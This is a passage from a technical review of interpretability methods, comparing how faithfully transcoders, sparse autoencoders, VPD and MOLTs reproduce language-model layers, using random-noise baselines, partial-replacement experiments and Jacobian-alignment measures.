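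End-to-end training also produced less consistent features across runs in one comparison, which is another reason to be careful with it. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and measured how similar each feature was to its closest match in the other run. The average cosine similarity for PLTs was 0.81 when they were trained to match MLP outputs and 0.44 when they were trained end to end. For CLTs, the figures were 0.61 and 0.35. It seems that many different sets of features can produce good predictions, and that matching the MLP outputs narrows the choice. The researchers are unsure how much weight this measure deserves, because a network may not have a single correct set of parts.

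### How far the comparison favours VPD

VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the original model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and keeps only those that matter for a given input. Its loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this stability partly to how VPD is built. The pieces add up to the original weights and use the original model's nonlinearities, so a selection of them is part of the MLP's computation, whereas a transcoder is a different function that imitates it.

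However, VPD's developers were testing a rival to their own method, and VPD's training prepared it for this test. Each training step removes varying combinations of pieces from different layers. The developers point out that these include patterns similar to both clean-input and error-propagating replacement. Each transcoder trained under only one protocol. A transcoder trained on a mixture of protocols might have been just as stable, but the experiment didn't include one.

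VPD's advantage on ordinary scores also depended on the transcoders' training loss. In their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders to match MLP outputs and replaced all four MLPs. VPD raised the loss less at a given level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per module, active units per MLP or active parameters. They acknowledge that this comparison was arguably unfair, because VPD trains on the predictions that the test measures. When the transcoders were trained on predictions too, VPD no longer led consistently. Under the clean-input protocol, PLTs with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

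They regard this difference as an expected downside of faithfulness, since a model that can compensate for its errors should predict better than one that can't. That may be right, but VPD could also be a less accurate approximation, and we can't tell which from these scores.

VPD's near-constant scores are also a little odd. Replacing one layer raised the loss by at least 0.32 nats, while replacing all four raised it by at most 0.42. If each layer lost different information, replacing all four should have raised it by about 1.3 nats. Perhaps the layers lose much of the same information, or some of their errors cancel. In either case, similar scores under all three protocols aren't enough to show that each layer is accurate.

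### Replacing only some of the layers

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* comes close to the missing experiment, because it trains transcoders to work in mixtures of original and replaced layers. The researchers wanted to know what changed when DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer model, to reason at length before answering. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, they replaced the MLP with the one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B plus a transcoder, which learned the difference between the two MLPs.

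With 28 layers, there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to combine original and replaced layers. The researchers trained on the combinations that switch from one model to the other only once, using a "bridging loss". Let $M^{\ell}$ be layer $\ell$ of the reasoning model and $\hat{M}^{\ell}$ the replaced version. Let $h_{\ell}$ and $\hat{h}_{\ell}$ be the hidden states (the residual streams) that the two models have after that layer, and let $y$ be the reasoning model's predictions. The two halves of the loss are

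$$\mathcal{L}^{r \to t} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(y \,\big\|\, (M^{L} \circ \cdots \circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat{h}_{\ell})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{t \to r} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(y \,\big\|\, (\hat{M}^{L} \circ \cdots \circ \hat{M}^{\ell+1})(h_{\ell})\right).$$

In the first half, the replaced layers run up to $\ell$, and the original model's remaining layers take their output. The second half starts with the original's layers and switches to the replaced ones after $\ell$. Calculating every term would take too much compute, so the researchers picked one switching layer at random for each training step. They trained on these losses together with the KL divergence of the full replacement, the NMSE of its hidden states and a sparsity penalty.

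They replaced the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer, and measured how far the predictions moved. With an average of 1.4 active features per layer, the KL divergence was always lower under partial replacement than under full replacement, and it fell steadily as they restored more of the original layers. They took this as a sign that each layer approximates its own target and that later layers aren't correcting the errors of earlier ones. If later layers corrected many earlier errors, restoring the original layers in their place would remove those corrections and could make the predictions worse.

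When the model was trained without the bridging loss, the NMSE of the hidden states stayed low, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, with the largest rise when the last $k$ layers were replaced.

A tiny error in the hidden state can accompany a large error in the predictions. Suppose, for example, that the hidden state has length 100 and its component along one direction equals the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. The original model gives each token a probability of 50%. The first replaced layer adds 3 units too many along this direction, and the second adds 3 too few.

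- With both layers replaced, the errors cancel and the KL divergence is zero. Between the two layers, the NMSE is 9/10,000, or 0.09%, so a penalty on hidden-state errors gives training little reason to correct the first layer.
- With only the first layer replaced, nothing removes the extra 3 units. One token's probability rises to 95%, and the KL divergence is 0.86.
- With only the second layer replaced, there is no extra to remove, but the layer still writes 3 units too few. The other token's probability rises to 95%, and the KL divergence is again 0.86.

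In the last case of the invented example, the second layer subtracts an error whether or not its input contains it. A layer could instead remove an error only when it detects one, which would do no harm to clean input. Removing the bridging loss raised KL most when the replaced layers came last and so received the original's hidden states, which is consistent with the layers subtracting errors that were absent. A simpler possible explanation is that, without the bridging loss, the replaced layers past the first had trained only on the replacement's own hidden states and so may have handled the original's badly.

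Once the bridging loss is included, good results with the first $k$ or last $k$ layers are less impressive than they appear, because the loss trains on those combinations. Replacing a single middle layer is a better check because it requires switching into the replacement and back out, which the bridging loss never covers. Small repairs may not show up even in this test if larger errors elsewhere add up instead of cancelling.

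These transcoders also had an easier task than ordinary ones, because they only had to model the effect of fine-tuning. Without transcoders, a hybrid of the earlier model's MLPs and the reasoning model's other parts agreed with the reasoning model's top token 71.5% of the time. Adding the transcoders raised this to between 86.4% and 90.8%, depending on their sparsity. A transcoder that replaces a whole MLP is likely to make larger errors, so bridging losses may not work as well for it.

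### Errors that build up in image models

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured how errors build up with depth in CLIP. They trained CLTs on recorded activations, then let the errors pass from layer to layer. CLIP's image network treats each patch of an image as a token and adds a summary token, whose final vector it uses to classify the image. A 12-layer version classifies 80.4% of images correctly on ImageNet-100, a test with 100 categories. When CLTs replaced the MLPs at every token, accuracy stayed at 80.4% with the last five layers replaced, but fell to 75.4% with the last nine and 68.9% with all twelve. When CLTs replaced the MLPs only at the summary token, accuracy was 80.9% with all twelve layers replaced.

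The good results are partly due to where the MLPs were replaced. Late errors pass through few remaining layers, and the final MLP's output at the patch tokens can't affect the classification. When the CLT replaces the MLPs only at the summary token, the patch tokens keep their original MLPs, so attention can still bring fairly accurate information to the summary token at every layer.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of agreement. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, one partial replacement scored 62.9% and the original scored 61.7%, so they must have given different answers on some images.

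The vision experiments also show that a modest difference in reconstruction can lead to a larger difference in accuracy. In a version of CLIP with smaller patches, Chatzoudis and colleagues compared three CLTs, each with a different sparsity rule. Averaged over layers, the CLTs explained 95.1%, 94.5% and 90.8% of the variance in the MLP outputs. With every MLP replaced at every token, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 83.1%, 80.9% and 70.8%, compared with 84.3% for the original model. The first and last CLTs differed by about 4 points in explained variance but by more than 12 in accuracy.

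Errors pass through even more layers in a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in several steps. The output of each step is the input to the next, so an error made in one step passes through all the layers again in the next. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model. They replaced 32 MLPs in the first 16 of its 57 blocks, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts in four steps. The final latents, the compressed vectors that a decoder turns into pixels, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original model's. In their example images, composition and object placement were the same, but textures and small objects differed.

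A similarity of 0.78 is hard to judge without knowing how similar two unrelated images would be. Mazur and colleagues' test of a local replacement model, which should match the original apart from rounding errors, helps a little. The average similarity was 0.985 when they used it for only the first step and 1.000 when they used it for only the last. So later steps can amplify even rounding errors, and some of the difference between the full replacement's images and the original's comes from the generation process's sensitivity to small changes.

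Each transcoder was trained separately to match the recorded outputs of its own MLP, so the transcoders could not learn to repair one another's errors. But the other 41 blocks came from the original model, which had learned to turn noisy inputs into clean images. Those blocks may have removed some of the transcoders' errors along with the noise, which would make the transcoders look more accurate in the images than they are.

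## Comparing a sparse autoencoder's errors with random errors of the same size

An error in one layer can fade or grow as later layers process it, and we can't predict which from its length. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared an SAE's errors with random errors of the same length. The SAE's errors changed the model's predictions more than twice as much as the random ones at every layer. Later that year, a better choice of random errors removed much of this difference, but the experiment still shows that errors of the same length can affect predictions differently, which makes reconstruction error alone a poor score.

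### Gurnee's experiment

For each activation $x$, Gurnee ran the model once with the SAE's reconstruction in its place and once with a random point $x_\epsilon$ at the same distance:

$$\|x_\epsilon - x\|_2 = \|\text{SAE}(x) - x\|_2 = \epsilon .$$

He then measured the KL divergence between each run's next-token predictions and the original model's. If only the size of an error mattered, the two divergences would be about equal.

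Gurnee tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The SAEs were from a public set by Joseph Bloom and had 32 features per residual-stream dimension. Gurnee used 2 million tokens, in passages of 128, and replaced the activations at every token, one layer at a time. Depending on the layer, the average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction as with the random point. The rise in cross-entropy loss was 2 to 4 times as large with the reconstruction.

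One possible cause was shrinkage. The sparsity penalty discourages large feature activations, so SAEs of that period tended to produce reconstructions that were too short. Gurnee tested this by shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction, and the predictions hardly changed. Lengthening the reconstruction to match the original didn't help either. A commenter on the post pointed out that rescaling corrects only uniform shrinkage, because an SAE that weakens some features more than others also gets the direction wrong.

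Another possible cause was that an SAE's errors at neighbouring tokens push in similar directions, while random errors are independent and partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, the 32nd in each passage. Both kinds of error did less damage, but the SAE's error still changed the prediction at that token more than twice as much as the random error did.

Individual tokens vary a lot around these averages. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random errors and compared them with the SAE's. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, and many others did far more. Across all tokens, the gap between the damage from the SAE's error and from random errors had almost no correlation with token frequency, although the tokens with the largest gaps looked rare. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap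 at others.

The gap was also much smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected this, because a residual-stream SAE replaces everything that earlier layers have added, while an attention SAE replaces only one layer's addition. A transcoder also replaces only one layer's addition, so the residual-stream ratios don't reliably predict the ratios for transcoders.

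### Why errors of equal length do unequal damage

Suppose a model uses a two-dimensional activation of (6, 8) to give two tokens a probability of 50% each. Moving the activation by 1 along the first axis changes the difference between the tokens' logits by 2, but moving it by 1 along the second changes that difference by only 0.2. Every error in the table has a length of 1 and so an NMSE of 1%.

| Error | KL divergence |
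|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.434 |
| (0, 1) | 0.005 |
| Random, all directions equally likely | 0.23 on average |
| Random, matched to the spread of the activations | 0.33 on average |

An SAE with the error (1, 0) does almost 90 times as much damage as one with the error (0, 1), even though both have the same reconstruction error. The first SAE does 1.9 times as much damage as a random error of the same size that is equally likely to point in any direction.

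In the last row, we assume the model's activations vary three times as widely along the first axis as along the second, and we draw the random errors in the same proportions. The bad SAE now does only 1.3 times as much damage as the baseline, even though the SAE has not changed.

Small errors behave in the same way in any number of dimensions. KL divergence is at its minimum when the error $\delta$ is zero, so it has no slope at that point and grows with the square of the error:

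$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta .$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, gives the sensitivity of the predictions to movement in each direction. Averaging over random errors of the same length in $d$ dimensions gives an approximate formula for the ratio that Gurnee measured, where $e$ is the SAE's error:

$$\text{ratio} \approx \frac{e^{\top} F e \,/\, \|e\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(F)\,/\,d} .$$

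The ratio divides the model's sensitivity in the direction of the SAE's error by its average sensitivity over all directions. If a model used $k$ of its $d$ dimensions equally and ignored the rest, an error entirely within the used dimensions would have a ratio of $d/k$. GPT-2's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would then mean that it uses about 170 to 350 of its 768 dimensions. We expect an SAE's errors to lie mostly in the used dimensions, because the activations lie there, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the SAE.

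### Was the random noise too mild?

Gurnee listed this possibility first among his hypotheses, using the example of a model that mostly ignores 500 of its 1,000 dimensions. Jack Lindsey gave a similar warning in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He had found that rescaling an SAE's features changed a four-layer model's loss more than random perturbations of the same size did. But he called isotropic noise, which favours no direction, arguably a weak baseline, because SAE features probably lie in the more important dimensions.

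One commenter suggested that Gurnee's result was weak evidence in favour of SAEs. If later layers read the activation along particular feature directions and small changes along each have no effect, a random error would do little because it is spread over many directions. An error of the same size along a few true feature directions would be large enough in each to change the computation. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then have consistently done far more damage than random ones, but in his data the damage varied widely.

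Logan Riggs, also replying under the post, tested random errors with the same cosine similarity as an SAE's reconstructions in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. For the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, random errors did more damage than the SAE, the opposite of Gurnee's result. Riggs's reconstructions there were less accurate than Gurnee's, and the damage from noise rose steeply once cosine similarity fell low enough. The ratio of SAE damage to random damage therefore depends on the layer and on the size of the error. A more accurate SAE could have a worse ratio than a less accurate one if random errors as small as its own did almost no damage.

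Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found this kind of insensitivity to small errors. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau around randomly generated activations. They also made the noise more realistic by drawing random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Moving a real activation towards another real one still changed the predictions sooner than moving it towards one of these random activations.

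Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from $x$ towards another activation $t$ means adding a multiple of $t - x$, which removes some of $x$ as well as adding some of $t$. They found that the removal accounted for much of the effect. Their improved baselines instead add the difference between two other activations:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\|x_1 - x_2\|} .$$

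Here $\alpha$ is the length of the error, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are either real activations or random ones with matching covariance $\Sigma$. Using matched noise changes the ratio's denominator to roughly $\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, which gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more.

They repeated Gurnee's experiment on GPT-2 small, again with about 2 million tokens, and again found that SAE errors did much more damage than isotropic noise. Most of the gap closed when they used the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL divergence as covariance-matched noise. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they don't explain why. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) say in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gurnee's effect disappeared under the new baseline, which is true on average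 at layer 6 but not at every layer.

The improved baseline also weakened some evidence in favour of SAEs. All the feature directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested changed the predictions more than isotropic noise did, as Lindsey had found. But whether they also changed the predictions more than covariance-matched noise depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Sparser SAEs had more influential features. Heimersheim has since added a note to his earlier post with Mendel saying he is less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

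The more recent *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) keeps the stricter controls. It compares six kinds of direction while holding the activation's length constant. As a control for directions built from pairs of activations that differ in a chosen concept, it uses directions built the same way from random pairs. These control directions have the statistics of real activations but no particular meaning.

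But matching the improved baseline is a low standard. Its noise is the difference between two real activations, which mixes together whatever distinguishes two unrelated pieces of text. An SAE that does as much damage as this noise is no better than one that makes a small, arbitrary change of content at every token. Lee and Heimersheim's result shows that SAE errors aren't unusually harmful for their size, but they could still be harmful enough to matter.

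### The structure of SAE errors

Gurnee had concluded that SAE errors are systematic, and Engels and colleagues found more direct evidence for this than his comparison with noise. They studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the error vectors and tested it on held-out tokens. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the errors' variance, depending on the SAE, whereas it could not have predicted errors unrelated to the activations. A linear prediction of the error's squared length usually did better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance.

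Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs of the same sparsity grew wider. If this trend continues, adding features won't remove all of the error. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part isn't simply made up of features the SAE hasn't learned yet. When they trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part left more variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54%), and its features were less interpretable.

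Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost cross-entropy roughly in proportion to that part's size, perhaps slightly more for the predictable part, so an error can be systematic without being especially harmful. The predictable part also had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. These SAEs were evidently removing some of the original activation, so noise that leaves it intact doesn't perfectly match their errors.

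Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction can dominate the usual error score. Language models produce extremely large activations in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models in the study, these activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

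The severity of this problem varies among released SAEs. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction by the overall unexplained fraction. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 but 1.02 to 1.05 for three older collections. For a set trained on Qwen models, it was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when they excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

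Such a direction could also spoil a covariance-matched baseline. In their GPT-2 data, it holds 97% of the variance, so about 86% of Gaussian noise vectors drawn with that covariance would have a larger component along it than along all the other directions combined. Yet less than 0.3% of the squared error of Delisle and Tan's SAEs lies along it, so the baseline would test sensitivity almost entirely in a direction where the SAEs make little error. Lee and Heimersheim probably avoided this problem, since their matched noise did nearly the same damage as differences between real activations, which should seldom involve an extreme token. Anyone repeating the experiment can check for the problem by comparing these two baselines.

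Two other studies from 2026 support the idea that an error's length is a poor guide to its effects. *ScopeSAE* (2026) splits the error into a part aligned with the model's predictions and a part at right angles to it. Adding the aligned part back lowered the loss by 0.111. According to the paper, reconstructions can do better than the original activations because they leave out the other part. Even if that is right, a reconstruction that improves the model's predictions is a less faithful copy because it changes them.

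*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the effects of changing single features predict the effect of changing several together. It compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three simple behaviours. The rank correlation between reconstruction error and getting the sign of the joint effect wrong was between −0.11 and −0.01, so an SAE's reconstruction accuracy on a prompt was almost no help in predicting these sign errors.

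### What a random baseline adds to a faithfulness report

A random baseline lets researchers tell whether a replacement does damage because its errors are large or because they lie in sensitive directions. A replacement with large errors in insensitive directions may need little improvement for predicting text, while one with small errors in sensitive directions may need a different training loss. The comparison is most informative when researchers use both isotropic and covariance-matched noise, test each layer separately, and report the spread across tokens as well as the mean.

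A replacement can also do well on this test because its training loss rewarded it for doing so. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained end to end and found that the SAEs' errors were long but did little damage at first. When they extended these errors beyond a length of about 50, the KL divergence rose sharply. (Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.) Like the end-to-end transcoders of Bushnaq and colleagues, these SAEs may make good predictions through different computations from the original model's. Lee and Heimersheim mention this risk for SAEs whose training ignores the activations of later layers.

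A random baseline also can't detect a wrong mechanism that makes no errors on the test text. The transcoder that reads "Paris" where the MLP reads "France" has an $\epsilon$ of zero on ordinary text, so the random point is the original activation and there is nothing to compare. Finding that fault requires a perturbation, which can also be in a random direction, as when Ameisen and colleagues perturb their 18-layer model.

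## Memorised data points and the Jacobian test

The transcoder that reads "Paris" instead of "France" has the wrong derivatives even on ordinary text, because its output doesn't change when "France" weakens slightly. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of all such derivatives, and each entry is the rate at which one output coordinate changes with one input coordinate. Comparing the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder therefore tests whether they respond the same way to tiny perturbations, using only inputs from ordinary text.

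In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah proposed adding this comparison to a transcoder's training loss. He tried it on a small example in which a transcoder memorises an input that its target treats like any other. He asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims. The example is still useful because we know exactly how the target works.

### One feature for one repeated input

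The target takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the target's neurons. Olah used a tanh sparsity penalty because, when penalising the plain sum of activations instead, the transcoder filled its spare capacity with duplicate features.

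He then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned a feature of the form

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(a\,p \cdot x - b),$$

which detects $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The target has nothing like it, since it handles each number separately.

The datapoint feature appeared even when only 5% of the inputs were copies of $p$. The features for the first three numbers had also changed direction so that they no longer activated on $p$, where they would have added to an output that was already correct. For example, a feature for the first number could compute $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$ instead of $x_1$. It would respond fully to (1, 0, 0) but not at all to $p$.

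Memorising is worthwhile because it reduces the sparsity penalty. The correct solution needs three active features at $p$, but the datapoint feature can replace all three. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, memorising reduces the average penalty per input by about $2\lambda r$. This reduction depends only on the product of $\lambda$ and $r$, which is consistent with Olah's experiments. He varied both the repetition and the penalty and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

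The saving has to outweigh any errors that the new feature causes on other inputs, but these errors can be very rare. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and each number is nonzero 10% of the time. The feature then activates only if the first three numbers add up to more than 2, which happens on about one in 48,000 ordinary inputs.

Language models are trained on text with many repeated passages, such as licence notices, so a transcoder could memorise passages for similar reasons. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's training text should reduce this, although common phrases would remain. A datapoint feature can still be correct, because language models memorise some passages themselves and a faithful transcoder should have features for those. A researcher who finds such a feature has to check whether the original model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

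### The right output with the wrong derivatives

This example shows what the datapoint feature gets wrong. Suppose the only active feature near $p$ is $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$. At $p$, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes (1, 1, 1) to the first three outputs, which is exactly right.

If the first input falls to 0.9, the target returns (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so all three of the transcoder's outputs change, to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

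The Jacobians at $p$ show this fault without any change to the input. On the first three dimensions they are

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two Jacobians differ by 1 in six places, so the squared difference is 6, while the output error is 0. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would credit each output equally to all three inputs, although only one of them affects that output.

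### Training on derivatives

It might seem more direct to compare weights, but networks with different weights can compute the same thing. We can reorder a ReLU layer's neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer does. The Jacobian stays the same under both changes. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum over the active neurons, in which each neuron contributes the product of its output and input weights:

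$$J(x) = \sum_{i \,\text{active}} w_i^{\text{out}} \left(w_i^{\text{in}}\right)^{\top}.$$

Olah therefore regards the Jacobian over many inputs as a natural standard form of the layer's weights. The Jacobian also shows which neurons are active together.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. Calculating it in full would take far too much compute for a language model. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, each MLP's Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries at every token. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

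$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{T}}\,v\|_2^2 .$$

This holds if the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The product $Jv$ is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along $v$, and we can calculate it without building $J$.

In the example above, let each of the three entries of $v$ be +1 or −1 at random. The squared difference is 12 for the two of the eight possible vectors whose entries all have the same sign, and 4 for the other six. The average is 6, the same as the full calculation.

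In Olah's toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature. The features for the first three numbers were still slightly rotated, so the repair was not perfect.

Researchers in other fields have also trained networks to match derivatives, a method called Sobolev training. *DeepLight* (2026) applies it to a network that predicts how light travels through body tissue. The network's inputs and outputs are images, so its Jacobian is also too large to calculate. Sampling one direction for each training image was enough to improve the network's derivatives and its performance on new data. This suggests that the random-vector estimate can work at high dimension, although this network didn't have to be sparse or interpretable.

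### How a transcoder could cheat

A transcoder can match the Jacobian at its training points without learning the right mechanism. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they incur little penalty, but they still have large derivatives. Defences against adversarial attacks have a similar problem, called gradient masking.

The datapoint feature could remain despite Jacobian matching if we add three features with activations $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.99)$, $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.99)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_3 - 0.99)$. Each one subtracts its activation from the two outputs that its input shouldn't affect. At $p$, each activation is only 0.01, so the outputs are 0.98 instead of 1, but the new features' derivatives cancel all six wrong entries in the Jacobian.

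| Solution at $p$ | Penalty on summed activations | Active features | Squared Jacobian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate features | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |
| Datapoint feature | 1.73 | 1 | 6 |
| Datapoint feature plus three corrections | 1.77 | 4 | 0 |

(The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector.)

The corrected transcoder is no better as an explanation, because lowering the first input to 0.9 still lowers all three outputs, to (0.88, 0.89, 0.89). A penalty on summed activations favours this memorised solution over the correct one, but a penalty on the number of active features doesn't. This is why the tanh penalty, which is closer to a count, helped significantly in Olah's experiments.

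He also suggests penalising the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. In our example, these sizes add up to 3 for the correct solution and about 7.2 for the cheat.

### Why a perfect match may be undesirable

Because of superposition, Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match a real MLP's Jacobian perfectly. Suppose an MLP spreads one concept over 10 neurons, each of which also helps represent other concepts. When the concept is present, all 10 neurons are active, and their derivatives include connections belonging to the other concepts. The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly it responds along each of its independent directions. Olah expects one large singular value for the concept that is present and nine small ones for everything else. A transcoder that reproduced the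 small values would copy a side effect of how the model stores its concepts.

This could considerably lower a good transcoder's score. If the large singular value were 3 and the nine small ones were each 1, a transcoder that captured only the large one would account for half of the Jacobian's squared size.

We can't easily tell which parts of a real Jacobian are safe to ignore. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a related problem, in which superposition produces useless connections between features. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread identifies such connections in a trained transformer by their effect on the training loss. Helpful and harmful connections were scattered across the whole range of sizes. That result concerns weights between features, not singular values, but it is a reason to doubt that the small parts of a Jacobian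 are always unimportant.

### Jacobian alignment in a language model

Shortly before Olah's note, other researchers at Anthropic had used Jacobians to score transcoders instead of to train them. Their measure, now called Jacobian alignment, treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine similarity:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (J_{\text{MLP}})_{ij}\,(J_{\text{T}})_{ij}}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{T}}\|_F}.$$

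Researchers average this alignment over tokens. The squared alignment at one token is the largest share of the MLP Jacobian's squared size that the transcoder's Jacobian could account for by rescaling. The datapoint feature has an alignment of 0.58 at $p$, so it could account for a third of the squared size. The "Paris" transcoder has an alignment of 0 if the "Paris" and "France" directions are at right angles.

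In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used the measure to argue for an alternative to transcoders. They worried that transcoders break computations into too many small pieces. They had found addition features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other work suggests that language models represent numbers in a geometric arrangement that lets the models add by simple transformations. Like a datapoint feature, a lookup table gives the right answers but misses that structure.

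Their alternative is a mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, while each unit of a MOLT applies a matrix to the input when it is active:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

The function $\phi$ determines whether unit $t$ is active, and $U_t V_t$ is the matrix the unit applies. At the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

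Lindsey and colleagues measured Jacobian alignment on the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing*. At the same L0, MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders, and larger transcoders seemed to score worse than smaller ones. Since reconstruction usually improves with size, a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error could choose the less faithful transcoder.

The researchers attribute the difference partly to rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can respond. Each active transcoder feature adds at most 1 to the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian, so the rank can't exceed the number of active features. A MOLT unit can add hundreds. The comparison also favours MOLTs for this reason, because one active unit with a rank of 512 is much more to explain than one active feature. The limit on rank depends on L0, so it doesn't explain why transcoders with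 the same L0 would get worse as they grew. Larger transcoders might have more room for specialised features like the lookup-table entries, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Gemma Scope transcoders compared with neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment on six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, a sparser and a denser one for each of the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. They used 64 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, and left out the first three tokens of each.

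They compared each transcoder with the MLP's own neurons. The two Jacobians have a similar form:

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = \sum_{\text{all neurons } i} d_i\, g_i(x)^{\top}, \qquad J_{\text{T}}(x) = \sum_{\text{active features } f} d_f\, e_f^{\top}.$$

Here $d$ is the direction a neuron or feature writes, $e_f$ is the direction a feature reads, and $g_i(x)$ is the gradient of neuron $i$'s activation. For the neuron baseline, they kept only the most active neurons at each token, as many as the transcoder had active features. Both Jacobians then have the same maximum rank, so this limit can't explain a difference between them. They also calculated the highest alignment any matrix of that rank could reach.

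Gemma 3 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the transcoders learned to predict the rescaled output. Shabalin and Piotrowski undid the rescaling before comparing Jacobians, because otherwise fewer than ten neurons or features would have dominated the score at many layers.

In the late layers, all six transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the neurons. The neurons came fairly close to the highest possible alignment, so using them gave most of the alignment a sparse replacement could achieve, without training one.

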